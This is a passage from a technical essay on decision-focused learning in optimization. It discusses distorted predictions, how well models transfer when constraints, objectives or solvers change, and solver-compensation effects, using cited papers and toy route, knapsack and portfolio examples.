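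When added up by channel, however, the predictions followed the true totals closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.94, but were mostly far too high. Every predicted total was at least 13, while most true totals were below 1. The model therefore passes the ranking step but fails the comparison of means. The best straight-line correction of a prediction leaves $1 - r^2$ of the outcome's variance unexplained. That is 6% here, so most of the error in the channel totals is easy to repair, unlike the errors for individual customers.

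In the same experiment, good decisions did not require distorted outputs. A random forest trained for accuracy reached about 72 customers and had the lowest squared error of all the models. The features in this synthetic problem contained almost everything needed to reconstruct the true probabilities. In the two problems that Wilder and colleagues built from real data, the features were much less informative, and the random forest made clearly worse decisions than the best decision-trained network.

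Some distortions are milder. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) scheduled electricity generation using more than eight years of real data. Training a model on the cost of the schedule lowered that cost by 38.6% compared with training on root mean squared error, but the model trained on root mean squared error had lower forecast error. That result does not establish whether an operator could still read the output as expected demand, because it includes neither a slope nor a comparison of means.

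### Inflated return forecasts

The clearest cases on real data come from finance. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, trained networks on daily returns of the stocks in the Dow 30 and S&P 100 indexes from 2010 to 2024. They compared forecasts for stocks the solver held with forecasts for those it left out, as in the third step of the check. Networks trained for accuracy made errors that varied randomly around zero for both groups. Networks trained for decisions made forecasts that were persistently too high for the stocks with the largest holdings, by 0.5 to 1.5 on the model's output scale, and too low by similar amounts for the stocks with the smallest holdings.

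Lee and colleagues call these biases "features, not flaws". That is reasonable as a judgment of the portfolios, since decision training raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) from 0.52 to 0.76 on the Dow stocks at a moderate level of risk aversion. But an investor who read the forecasts as expected returns would be badly misled about the stocks in the portfolio.

In *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) found a similar pattern with SPO+ and a linear model. They tested monthly trading from 2020 to 2026 on the Dow stocks and two sets of exchange-traded funds. In all three, the SPO+ forecasts were far more spread out than the realized returns or the forecasts of a model trained for accuracy. They conclude that the outputs are better read as scores that induce decisions than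 as calibrated forecasts.

They also link the inflated forecasts to excessive trading, but the accuracy-trained model's results cast doubt on that link. At the lowest risk aversion, the SPO+ portfolios replaced 96%, 84% and 90% of their holdings each month, while the accuracy-trained portfolios replaced 93%, 83% and 90%. High turnover is therefore not a well-supported effect of decision training in this setting, though inflated forecasts are.

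### Why the risk term did not hold the scale

These portfolio problems add a quadratic risk term to the linear objective. The solver maximizes $\hat\mu^\top w - \lambda\, w^\top \Sigma w$, where $\hat\mu$ contains the predicted returns, $w$ the portfolio weights, $\Sigma$ the covariances of the returns and $\lambda$ the investor's risk aversion. (Wang and Hasuike also subtract trading costs.) The risk term does not depend on the forecasts, so one might expect it to fix their scale, as the congestion term did for the vans.

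Lee and colleagues show that, without constraints, the best portfolio for forecast returns $\hat\mu$ is $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu$, where $\lambda$ is the investor's risk aversion and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of returns. Doubling the forecasts therefore doubles every position. If the true returns are $\mu$, the gradient of the investor's true utility with respect to the forecasts is $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \hat\mu)$, which is zero only when the forecasts are correct.

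Real portfolios have constraints, and these can undo the effect. Suppose an investor must divide all her money between two uncorrelated stocks, may not bet against either, and has a risk aversion of 1. Each stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, or a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.0025. The best share for the first stock is

$$w_1 = \frac12 + \frac{\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2}{4\lambda\sigma^2},$$

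limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the first stock's forecast is 0.4 percentage points higher, it gets 90% of the money. At 0.5 points it gets everything, and it still gets everything at 50 points. The risk term fixes the scale only while the predicted gap is below half a percentage point.

Training data easily push a model past that limit. The loss compares each decision with the best portfolio for the returns that actually occurred, and the returns of two such stocks often differ by several percentage points in a single month. The best portfolio in hindsight therefore usually puts everything in one stock, and a flexible model that fits individual months will tend to do the same. Lee and colleagues' portfolios fit this explanation. When no stock could exceed a fifth of the portfolio, decision training always gave five stocks, the fewest allowed, at every level of risk aversion they tried.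 Accuracy training gave an average of 6.1 to 7.5 stocks, rising with risk aversion.

Once the forecasts are past the limit, the gradient may be unable to bring them back. *You Shall Pass* (Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt, 2023) proves that the training gradient vanishes whenever the direction of true improvement lies entirely in the span of the active constraints' normals, even if the objective is curved. The tangent-space theorem gives the same result for problems that meet its conditions. In the two-stock example, lowering an exaggerated gap from 50 points to 49 changes nothing, so training does not push the gap down. In the paper's portfolio tests, gradients shrank quickly during training, especially at low risk aversion. Its remedy prevents the gradient from vanishing and lowers regret, but the model's output can no longer be read as a predicted return, because it is now a point that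 the solver projects onto the feasible region.

A stall of this kind probably explains the portfolio result in *TaskMet*, although Bansal and colleagues did not test for it. In Shah and colleagues' setup, the outputs lie between −1 and 1, risk aversion is 0.1, and the risk term uses correlations, so each stock has a variance of 1. The predicted gap between two uncorrelated stocks would have to reach 0.2 before one got all the money. The typical error was 0.02 for accuracy-trained forecasts and about 0.9 for decision-trained ones, which suggests that the decision-trained outputs were close to the limits of the range. Gaps between such outputs can far exceed 0.2. The risk term still affected which portfolio was best, which would explain why the decisions became worse, but it could not bring the forecasts back.

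### Which uses survive a failed check

Training directly supports using the outputs only for the original decision. If the constraints, objective and solver stay the same, low regret on held-out data is sufficient evidence for that use, whatever the output values are.

Most other uses depend on the level or scale of the outputs. A dispatcher who adds up predicted road times to quote an arrival time needs the totals to be right, and so does a manager who uses them to budget drivers' hours for next month. An alarm set to go off when a predicted trip exceeds 45 minutes may never go off if the outputs are a tenth of the true times, or may go off constantly if they are shifted far upward. Telling a user "We avoided route B because it would take 3 minutes" is also false if 3 is only a score that made the solver choose A.

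The outputs can still support some weaker uses if they pass the relevant step of the check, which low regret does not guarantee. If the gaps between routes have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, the dispatcher can say that A should be 2 minutes faster than B, even if both predicted times are wrong. If the outputs rank mornings correctly, an alarm can flag the highest 5% of outputs instead of using a threshold in minutes.

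### Correcting the outputs after training

The regression in the second step also provides a possible repair, which is to replace each output $\hat c$ with $a + b\,\hat c$. Its safety depends on whether all components share the same correction.

The earlier example with two routes and three traffic levels shows the difference. The table gives the outputs of its zero-regret model before correction, after one regression for both routes together, and after a separate regression for each route.

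| Traffic level | True times (A, B) | Original outputs | One shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 12 | 0, 1.5 | 6.6, 13.7 | 7, 12 |
| 1 | 11, 12 | 1, 1.5 | 11.3, 13.7 | 13, 12 |
| 2 | 20, 12 | 2, 1.5 | 16.1, 13.7 | 19, 12 |
| Mean squared error | | 136 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Wrong decisions | | none | none | at level 1 |

The shared correction multiplies every output by about 4.7 and adds about 6.6. It removes 97% of the squared error and cannot change the decision, because it treats both routes alike, but it still predicts times for route B that are 1.7 minutes too long. The separate corrections remove that bias but reproduce the least-squares lines exactly, including the wrong choice at level 1, so for this model they undo the whole benefit of decision training.

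Applying the same correction to every output can still change the decision. In a linear problem, multiplying every output by the same number leaves the best decision unchanged only if that number is positive. In the problem of picking the best of 50 resources, the regression would give a negative multiplier, and applying it would make the solver pick the worst resources. Adding the same number to every output is safe only if every feasible decision uses the same number of components. For example, a route made of two roads with predicted times of 5 minutes each beats a single road of 11 minutes, but adding 2 minutes to every road makes the two-road route slower, at 14 minutes against 13.

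Rescaling can also change the decision when the objective has a nonlinear part. Wang and Hasuike rescaled each month's forecasts so that the lowest became −10% and the highest +10%. This kept their order and would not have changed a fully invested portfolio with a purely linear objective. With risk and trading costs in the objective, annual returns at the lowest risk aversion went from −0.3% to −4.5% on the Dow stocks, from 11.1% to 7.5% on one set of funds and from 1.4% to −6.0% on the other. These results show that the portfolios changed, but the backtest is too short to establish that rescaling generally lowers returns.

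Clipping, which replaces any forecast beyond ±10% with the limit, had a larger effect. On the Dow stocks it roughly halved volatility and lowered monthly turnover from 96% to 59%, probably because many stocks then tied at the limit and the division of money among them depended only on the risk term. Neither method calibrates the forecasts. Rescaled forecasts still have a 20-point gap between the best and worst assets every month, including months when all the assets move together.

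It is safer to leave the solver's inputs alone and give people a separately corrected copy. The correction should be fitted on one part of the held-out data and tested on another. The corrected copy works for arrival times and budgets, but it can contradict the decision. At traffic level 1, the driver would see 13 minutes for the recommended route and 12 for the alternative. The recommendation is right but the displayed times are wrong, and no straight-line correction can fix the times for route A at all three levels.

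## Reusing the predictor when the constraints change

The prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ gives the driver no regret as long as all three routes are open. If route A closes, the solver chooses C, predicted at 2, over B, predicted at 3. C takes 20 minutes and B would have taken 12, so the regret rises from 0 to 8 minutes, although neither the model nor the traffic has changed. The same closure lowers the regret of the more accurate prediction $(12.5, 12, 20)$ from 2 minutes to 0.

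A closure can raise regret only when it removes the solver's choice. Closing B or C leaves $(1, 3, 2)$ at zero regret, because the solver still picks A. More generally, if new constraints only remove decisions and the old choice remains available, the solver makes it again (ties aside). Its regret cannot rise, because the best remaining decision is no better than the best one before. If the old choice is removed, the solver has to use its second choice. That choice may be poor, because regret on the open network did not depend on how the model ranked B and C that morning.

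### Why accuracy carries over and low regret does not

For accurate predictions there is a guarantee. Liu proves that, for any feasible region $S$,

$$\text{regret}_S(\hat c, c) \le \lVert \hat c - c \rVert \cdot \text{diam}(S),$$

where $\lVert \hat c - c \rVert$ is the length of the prediction error and $\text{diam}(S)$, the diameter, is the largest distance between two feasible decisions. To see why, let $\hat w$ be the decision made from the prediction and $w^*$ the truly best one, and split the regret in two:

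$$c^\top(\hat w - w^*) = (c - \hat c)^\top(\hat w - w^*) + \hat c^\top(\hat w - w^*).$$

The last term is never positive, because $\hat w$ has the lowest predicted cost in $S$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the other term is at most the length of the error times the distance between the two decisions, and this distance cannot exceed the diameter.

The proof does not depend on the region on which the model was trained, so a small prediction error limits regret on every region where someone later uses the model. Any two of the driver's routes are $\sqrt 2$ apart, and the prediction $(12.5, 12, 20)$ has an error of length 2.5, so she can lose at most about 3.5 minutes, whichever routes are closed. A closure never weakens the bound, because removing decisions cannot increase the diameter. The prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ has an error of length 22, which gives a bound of about 31 minutes. That bound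 is useless, because even the worst route loses only 10.

Low regret on one region gives no such bound on regret on another. Suppose route C took 1,000 minutes instead of 20. The prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ would still have zero regret with all routes open, but 988 minutes of regret with A closed. Any multiple of the old regret is zero, so none can bound the new regret.

Some errors that regret ignores stay harmless when the constraints change. Rescaling the prediction by a positive factor changes no decision on any fixed region, and adding $A^\top v$ changes none as long as the new region obeys equality constraints with the same matrix $A$. We can therefore replace $\hat c$ in the bound by $k\hat c + A^\top v$, choosing the positive $k$ and the $v$ that bring it closest to the truth. After this correction, the predictions $(1, 1.2, 2)$ and $(-4, -2, 6)$ have no error left, and they lead to the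 best open route whichever road closes. The prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ still has an error of length 7.3 after the best such correction. Errors can become harmful if regret ignores them only because the prediction stays in the right normal cone, or if they are shifts by $A^\top v$ whose equality constraint will change.

The guarantee also fails if the new constraint contains the predictions themselves. Suppose the company adds a rule that no trip may take longer than 15 minutes, and checks it against the predicted times. The prediction $(100, 120, 200)$, which leads to the best route under every closure, now rules out all three routes. With the prediction $(1, 3, 2)$, every route passes the check, so if A closes the solver picks C and breaks the rule by 5 minutes. Even knowing the mean perfectly may not help, because Liu warns that a decision that satisfies a constraint on average can violate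 it in many individual cases. For example, a route that averages 14 minutes may often take more than 15. For stocking several products under uncertain demand, Liu cites counterexamples in which no single predicted demand vector leads to the best decision.

### Crossing the grid in another direction

Most evaluations of decision-focused learning use the same feasible region for training and testing. In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, Lee, Jin and Lee instead trained models under one set of constraints and tested them under others without retraining. They ran every test with five random seeds.

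Their shortest-path problem uses the same grid, linear model and polynomial costs as Elmachtoub and Grigas's, with degrees of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and no noise. There are 1,000 cases for training, 500 for deciding when to stop training and 500 for testing. In training, all trips run from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, along roads that lead right or down. In the shifted test, trips run from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, along roads that lead right or up, but the procedure that generates the costs stays the same.

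They compared squared-error training with five decision-focused methods: SPO+, PFYL, DBB, LAVA and their own PEAR. PFYL and DBB keep the original solver and learn from how its decisions respond to altered predictions. LAVA avoids calling the solver during training by comparing the best decision with the neighboring vertices of the feasible region. The table gives total regret as a percentage of the total cost of the best routes. Its last column gives the squared error of the predictions at degree 8.

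| Training method | Degree 2, original | Degree 2, shifted | Degree 8, original | Degree 8, shifted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14 | 0.14 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 4.59 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 5.23 |
| PFYL | 0.18 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.3 | 5.64 |
| DBB | 0.51 | 3.6 | 14.8 | 31.1 | 5.65 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 43.4 | 6.24 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 123.4 | 7.89 |

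At degree 8, SPO+ had less than a third of the regret of squared-error training on the original trips, but three times its regret on the new ones. On the new trips, LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the best routes. Squared-error training performed about the same in both directions.

The results at degree 2 are more troubling because they suggest that a good model class does not prevent the problem. A linear model is nearly adequate there, and SPO+ gained almost nothing over squared error on the original trips. On the new trips, SPO+ had 9.4% regret, compared with 0.14% for squared error.

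At degree 8, the methods also rank in the same order by squared error and by regret after the shift, except for PFYL and DBB, which are practically tied on both measures. This is unsurprising given the error-times-diameter bound, although the bound does not guarantee it. At degree 2, however, PFYL has the largest squared error (1.78) but no more regret after the shift than SPO+ (0.31). Part of PFYL's error may be a wrong scale, which is harmless under any constraints.

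After the shift, PEAR had the lowest regret of the decision-focused methods at every degree. At degree 6, its regret was 7.1%, compared with 6.5% for squared-error training, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. PEAR's updates restore some of the error component that, by the tangent-space theorem, is missing from the regret gradient. Lee, Jin and Lee varied how much is restored only under the original constraints, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the projection and how much from restoring that component.

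### What happens to the roads when the direction changes

The model has 40 outputs, one for each road of the original network, and Lee, Jin and Lee do not specify how they assigned these to the roads of the new one. Each output may have stayed with its stretch of road, now usable in the other direction, or they may have assigned the outputs to the new roads in list order. FinJun's *PEAR*, the paper's code repository, has a separate script for this test, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

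The main conclusion holds either way, provided that the true costs moved together with the predicted ones. The squared-error results suggest that they did, because accurate predictions would also have become useless if the predicted costs had ended up on different roads from the true ones. Instead, regret stayed at 0.14% at the first of the four degrees and fell at the other three, from 1.97% to 1.95%, 6.56% to 6.53% and 15.4% to 14.0%.

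A second discrepancy is harmless. One description of the new trips has them start where another has them end. If roads cost the same in both directions, reversing a route doesn't change its cost, so the two versions are the same problem.

If each output did stay with its road, the geometry of the grid explains why low regret transferred so badly. In one small square, for example, the top, right, left and bottom roads might take 4, 4, 6 and 5 minutes. On the original trip, from top left to bottom right, the driver can go top then right in 8 minutes, or left then bottom in 11. A model that predicts 2, 6, 6 and 5 for the four roads gets both totals right. On the new trip, from bottom left to top right, she can go left then top in 10 minutes, or bottom then right in 9. The model predicts 8 and 11 for these routes, so she takes the slower one.

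The model's error is a shift of 2 minutes in the potential of the top-right corner. The shift cancels on the original trip because one road leads into that corner and the other leads out. On the new trip both roads lead into it, so the shift does not cancel. Across the whole grid, the 16 differences that decide the original trips do not determine any of the 16 that decide the new ones. A model could therefore predict every difference between the original routes exactly and still get the new comparisons wrong. Regret and SPO+ leave such shifts uncorrected, whereas squared error penalizes the error on each road.

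Lee, Jin and Lee suggest that the methods that failed had memorized optimal paths instead of learning costs that transfer. Memorization may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the failure.

Two features of the test limit what it implies for a real company. It is unusually severe because none of the original routes remain available, whereas an ordinary road closure leaves most routes open. It may also make the accurate model look better than it would in practice, because travel times on real streets often differ by direction, especially at rush hour. A model that is accurate for trips into town may therefore be quite inaccurate for trips out.

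### A smaller or larger knapsack

In the knapsack tests, the model predicts the values of 100 items, and the solver picks the most valuable set whose weight stays within the capacity. Lee, Jin and Lee trained with a capacity of half the total weight of all the items, then tested the same models at 30%, 70% and 90%. These are the results at degree 8, with regret as a percentage of the best achievable value:

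| Training method | 30% | 50% (training) | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.25 | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 1.98 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 3.07 |
| PFYL | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 3.31 |
| DBB | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.85 | 4.26 |
| LAVA | 7.20 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 5.40 |
| PEAR | 1.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Here decision training often kept its advantage. At 30% capacity, all the decision-focused methods except LAVA had lower regret than squared-error training, and at 70% all of them did. But at 90%, squared-error training beat every decision-focused method except PEAR. The same was true at degrees 2, 4 and 6. At degree 2 and 90% capacity, squared-error training had 0.14% regret, compared with 5.1% for PFYL and 6.2% for DBB. SPO+ reached the ten-minute training limit in every knapsack test, so more training might have improved its results.

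PEAR had the lowest regret in nearly all of these tests, but SPO+ did slightly better at 30% for degrees 2 and 4. Lee, Jin and Lee nevertheless describe PEAR as consistently the best.

Part of the rise in regret at 30% occurs because the same prediction errors lead to more regret in the tighter problem. Regret under squared-error training rose from 2.29% to 4.25%, even though its loss does not involve capacity. Comparing each method only with its own earlier score would not separate this effect from a failure of transfer.

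Lee, Jin and Lee attribute the difference from the shortest-path results to the knapsack's dependence on the ranking of values, which decision training captures. But route choice also depends only on comparisons, so a better explanation may be that the errors hidden in training mostly stay harmless when the capacity changes. If items can be split, the solver takes them in order of predicted value per unit of weight until the knapsack is full. Adding the same amount per unit of weight to every prediction doesn't change this order, and a different capacity moves only the cut-off. A capacity of 50% requires the model to sort items around the middle of the order, while a capacity of 90% requires it to find the worst ones, which training gave it little reason to tell apart.

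Large capacities also expose errors in the level of the predicted values. The solver leaves out any item with a negative predicted value, even if there is room for it. In these tests every true value is positive, so leaving out an item that would fit is always a mistake. At 50% capacity the mistake often has no effect, because other items fill the knapsack first. It could account for some of the regret at 90%, which would be easy to check by counting the negative predictions.

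### Allowing an investor to sell short

The third test uses real daily returns for S&P 100 stocks from 2010 to 2024. The model forecasts returns for the next 21 trading days from the previous 63, and a solver with a quadratic risk term chooses the portfolio. The solver could only buy stocks during training, but in the shifted tests it could also sell them short (bet that they would fall), up to a limit per stock of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the portfolio's value. QPTH and CvxpyLayers are standard tools for computing gradients through a solver.

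| Training method | No short selling (training) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 90.8 | 119.9 | 126.4 | 130.6 | 138.3 |
| PEAR | 85.4 | 124.1 | 136.5 | 142.6 | 153.4 |
| QPTH | 87.9 | 129.3 | 145.5 | 152.4 | 162.4 |
| CvxpyLayers | 87.4 | 129.8 | 149.0 | 156.9 | 167.6 |

Squared-error training had the highest regret under the original constraint, though by less than the variation between seeds. It had the lowest regret under every new constraint. Its forecasts were also more accurate, with a normalized squared error of 1.11, compared with 1.46 to 1.49 for the decision-trained models.

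Short selling gives the solver more room to act on a bad forecast. With 100 stocks, allowing short positions of up to 10% per stock makes the feasible region 11 times as wide. The error-times-diameter bound still holds when the objective contains a known risk term, so the same error can now do far more harm. In these tests the bound is only a guide, because the risk estimate also uses the forecasts. Decision training is known to exaggerate the gaps between stocks, and an exaggerated gap that would have led the solver to hold none of a stock can now lead it to make a large bet against that stock.

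Still, these results are a poor argument for using the accuracy-trained model. Once short selling is allowed, all four models have regret above 100%, which means that their portfolios' returns, after the penalty for risk, were negative on average.

### Testing a predictor against future constraints

Because the outcome depends so much on which constraint changes, the practical approach is to test the changes that might really happen. This requires the same held-out data as the check on predictive meaning, with a true cost for every option. It usually takes little computing because the first round requires no training.

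1. List the plausible constraints. For a delivery company these might be the closure of each main road, a smaller fleet, a new depot and the closures that tend to happen together. The list should include loosened constraints as well as tightened ones, since the knapsack models failed in both directions. If a new constraint would use the predictions themselves, check their units first.
2. For each change that only removes options, count how often it forbids the decision that the solver now makes. If that happens in 2% of cases, regret can rise only in those.
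3. Freeze the predictor and solve every held-out case under each new constraint, once with the predicted costs and once with the true ones. The grid has 40 possible single-road closures, so 500 cases need 40,000 solves, which is trivial for a problem of that size.
4. Score a two-stage model, fitted to the same training data, on the same cases. Its regret shows how much harder the new problem is for a model that did not specialize in the old one.
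5. Repeat this for several training seeds and compare the two models seed by seed. The average can hide a bad result, so record the worst cases too.

The company should choose a rule for what to do next before the scores arrive. A reasonable one is to set the highest regret the business can tolerate and use whichever frozen model does better, as long as its regret stays below that limit. If neither model stays below the limit, the company should retrain on the new constraint.

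With a 5% limit on regret, this rule would lead to different decisions about SPO+ across the tests by Lee, Jin and Lee. When the knapsack shrinks to 30% at degree 8, the company keeps the SPO+ model, which has 2.0% regret against 4.3% for the two-stage model. For the new direction across the grid at degree 2, it switches to the two-stage model, which has 0.14% regret against 9.4% for SPO+. At degree 8 both models exceed the limit, with 14.0% and 43.4%, so the company has to retrain. Retraining would probably help a great deal, because SPO+ reached 4.4% in the original direction and the procedure that generates the costs favors neither direction.

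Some decisions from an accurate model need no scoring. Liu describes the distance to degeneracy, which is how far a prediction can move before the best decision changes. If A closes, $(12.5, 12, 20)$ puts B ahead of C by 8 minutes, so the distance is $8/\sqrt2$, or about 5.7. Any error smaller than that leaves B the right choice, so a company that knows its error on each of the two routes stays below 4 minutes can rely on the decision. For $(1, 3, 2)$ the distance is 0.7 and the error on those two routes is about 20, so the company has no such assurance.

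The same idea can leave a company short of data for retraining. Liu describes methods that save money by no longer measuring costs in a situation once every plausible cost vector leads to the same decision. For example, if A is clearly the quickest route on rainy mornings, the company can stop timing B and C in the rain. But after A closes, the company needs those times. A company that expects its constraints to change should therefore spend part of its measuring budget on options its solver currently rejects.

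## Reusing the predictor when the objective or the solver changes

When a road closes, the solver still compares predicted times only with other predicted times. But with a toll, the solver has to add a known amount to a predicted time, which makes sense only if both are in the same units.

### A toll and a train

The prediction $(1, 1.2, 2)$ ranks the routes correctly, but every number is a tenth of the true time. Suppose route A now carries a toll that the driver values at 1 minute. A's true total is then 11 minutes, including the toll, and A is still the best route. But the solver adds 1 to A's predicted time of 1, gets 2, and picks B, which has a predicted time of 1.2. The driver's true total is therefore 12 minutes instead of 11.

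Only a toll above 2 minutes should move her to B, but with this prediction any toll above 0.2 does. With the inflated prediction $(100, 120, 200)$, the solver instead stays with A until the toll reaches 20, so a toll of 5 leaves her with a total of 15 minutes on A when B would take 12.

Adding 100 to every true time doesn't change the solver's choice here. The prediction $(110, 112, 120)$ gives 111 for A with the 1-minute toll and 112 for B, so the solver still picks A. But this prediction can fail when there is an alternative whose time is known. If a train takes 15 minutes, the solver compares 15 with 110 and picks the train, although A takes 10. With the prediction $(1, 1.2, 2)$, the solver correctly picks A over that train, but it would also pick A, a 10-minute drive, over a train that takes 5.

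An accurate prediction is safe in all these cases. Adding the same known amounts to the predicted and true costs leaves the prediction error unchanged, so the bound of error times diameter still holds.

### Weights, risk and penalties

A company that starts to care about fuel might minimize time plus $\lambda$ times fuel, where $\lambda$ is the number of extra minutes it would accept to save a liter. If the predicted times are $k$ times the true ones, the solver effectively uses a weight of $\lambda/k$. For example, if the predictions are a tenth of the true times, fuel counts ten times as much as the company intended. The company can correct for a constant $k$ by measuring it and multiplying $\lambda$ by it, but no single weight works if $k$ varies with the traffic.

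Risk aversion is a weight of the same kind. Suppose the first of the two stocks in the earlier example has a true expected monthly return 0.4 percentage points higher than the second, so that an investor with a risk aversion of 1 should put 90% of her money into it. If she relies on a decision-trained model that forecasts a gap of 50 percentage points, she puts everything into the first stock, which lowers her risk-adjusted return by only 0.005 percentage points a month. If her risk aversion rises to 10, the right share falls to 54%, but the forecast still leads her to put everything into the first stock. The loss is now about 1.06 percentage points a month, some 200 times as large.

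A new nonlinear objective can also make previously harmless errors matter, because it can change which constraints are active. In the van example, the prediction $(11.5, 13.5, 40)$ led to the best plan because only the gap between A and B mattered. Suppose the fleet grows until each route slows down by $20w_i$ minutes instead of $5w_i$. The best plan now sends 18% of the vans by C. The solver sends none, because the predicted time for C is 40 minutes instead of the true 20, and the average trip takes a minute longer than under the best plan.

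Penalties for a shortfall are harder, because even an accurate forecast may lead to poor decisions when they change. Suppose a shop orders exactly the demand that its model predicts, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. A unit costs 1 in advance and 2 in a last-minute purchase. Ordering 50 units minimizes the expected cost, so a model trained for decisions learns to predict 50. If the last-minute price rises to 10, the best order is 90, with an expected cost of 95. The old model still predicts 50, which raises the expected cost to 175. A model trained on squared error would do no better, since it would predict the mean, which is also 50. The shop needs a forecast of the whole distribution of demand, from which it can work out the best order for any price.

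*Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (Silvestri, Berden and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how strongly the penalty affects a model's outputs. In one problem, the model predicts how much of each of ten items the user will need, and the solver chooses which bundles to buy to cover those needs. Raising the penalty for missing units from 1 to 10 lowered the share of plans that fell short from 94% to 54%, but doubled the squared error of the predictions. The model had apparently learned to predict larger needs as a safety margin. In a knapsack problem with unknown weights there was no such shift, and nearly all plans needed correction at every penalty. Silvestri and colleagues trained a new model for each penalty, so these results do not measure how much worse a model trained with one penalty performs under another.

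Some methods deliberately build a preference between violating constraints and making costly decisions into the training loss. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight to set this trade-off. A user who later wants fewer violations needs a model trained with a different weight.

The arithmetic in the toll, train and investor examples proves that a predictor with zero or tiny regret can fail under a new objective, but it doesn't show how often trained models do.

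### How training compensates for a solver's errors

Many problems are too large to solve exactly thousands of times, so training often uses a relaxation, a smoothed problem, a heuristic or a solver with a time limit. The loss then scores the decisions this approximate method returns. If the method makes systematic errors, training can lower the loss by distorting the predictions until the errors cancel.

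Suppose the driver's car has a fast route planner that favors main roads, in effect adding 3 minutes to A. Route A takes 10 minutes on quiet mornings and 13 on busy ones, B always takes 12, and the two kinds of morning are equally common. With an accurate predictor, the planner chooses B on quiet mornings, which takes 2 minutes longer than A. A predictor trained through the planner can fix this by predicting 3 minutes too little for A.

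| Predictor | Predicted time for A (quiet, busy) | Average regret with the planner | Average regret with an exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10, 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained through the planner | 7, 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the second predictor, the better solver makes worse decisions. On busy mornings it chooses A, with a predicted time of 10 minutes, where the planner chose B, with a predicted time of 12. Anyone monitoring predicted travel times would record a gain of 2 minutes, but the drive actually takes 1 minute longer.

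A predictor that gave 7 and 13 minutes would do well with both solvers, but nothing in the training favors it. If traffic varies continuously and the predictions vary continuously with it, no predictor can lead both solvers to the faster route at every traffic level. The planner switches routes when A's predicted time is 3 minutes below B's, so for zero regret, the predicted gap must be 3 minutes at the traffic level where both routes actually take the same time. In slightly heavier traffic, B is faster, but A's predicted time is still almost 3 minutes lower, so an exact solver takes A.

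The damage is limited if the training solver closely approximates the exact one. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) shows that the approximation error bounds the loss from training with an approximate solver and deciding with the exact one. A simple version of the argument assumes that, for any predictor, swapping the solvers changes the average true cost by at most $\varepsilon$. The best predictor for the exact solver then has an average cost at most $\varepsilon$ higher with the approximate solver. The predictor trained with the approximate solver does at least as well with that solver, and switching it to the exact one adds at most another $\varepsilon$, so its average cost is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best.

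Smoothing the solver during training tends to distort the predictions, and the distortion remains when the solver is replaced. Suppose the vans cause no real congestion, but training adds the term $5\sum_i w_i^2$ so that the plan responds gradually to the predictions. The smoothed plan sends every van by A only if A is predicted to be at least 10 minutes faster than B, so training pushes the predicted gap from the true 2 minutes toward 10. An exact solver without the extra term still correctly picks A. But if A then gets a 5-minute toll, the exaggerated gap keeps the vans on A when they should switch to B.

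### Evidence from approximate inference

The clearest results come from probabilistic models of many linked variables, such as the pixels of an image. Exact calculation with these models is usually too slow, so an approximate inference method plays the role of the solver. *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields* (Wainwright, 2006) analyzes fitting such a model and then using it to clean up a noisy observation, with the same approximation in both steps. The fitted parameters stay wrong even with unlimited data. Yet when the new observation is pure noise, the errors from the parameters and the approximation cancel exactly, because the fitting step chose the parameters for which the approximate method returns the true probabilities. An exact method would get some of those probabilities wrong with the same parameters, since different parameters imply different exact probabilities.

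Wainwright also tested the same approximate method with the true parameters instead of the wrong ones, on a grid of 64 variables. The true parameters led to larger errors when the signal was weak (up to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean signal) and slightly smaller errors when it was stronger. Correcting a predictor can therefore make results worse if its errors were offsetting those of a solver that is still in use.

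In *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, Kulesza and Pereira construct a case in which swapping the solver reverses every answer. The task is to label a group of four linked nodes as all $+1$ or all $-1$. The exact method adds two scores and returns the sign of the sum. A popular approximation, loopy belief propagation, in effect multiplies the second score by about 1.09 before adding. With the weights $(1, -1)$, one training case has scores of 1 and $-0.95$, and its correct label is $-1$. The exact sum is 0.05, while the approximate sum is about $-0.03$. The other case is its mirror image, so the approximation labels both correctly and the exact method gets both wrong. With the weights $(-1, 1)$, the exact method labels both correctly and the approximation gets both wrong.

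This proves that a complete reversal is possible, but both cases fall in the narrow range where the two methods disagree. Kulesza and Pereira also show that a standard learning algorithm, the perceptron, moves away from the weights that suit the approximation, so ordinary training might never have found them. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Learning Error Analysis for Structured Prediction with Approximate Inference* that learning with approximate inference can perform as well as learning with exact inference. This result is compatible with compensation, which helps as long as the model and the approximation are used together.

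### From a relaxation to the integer problem

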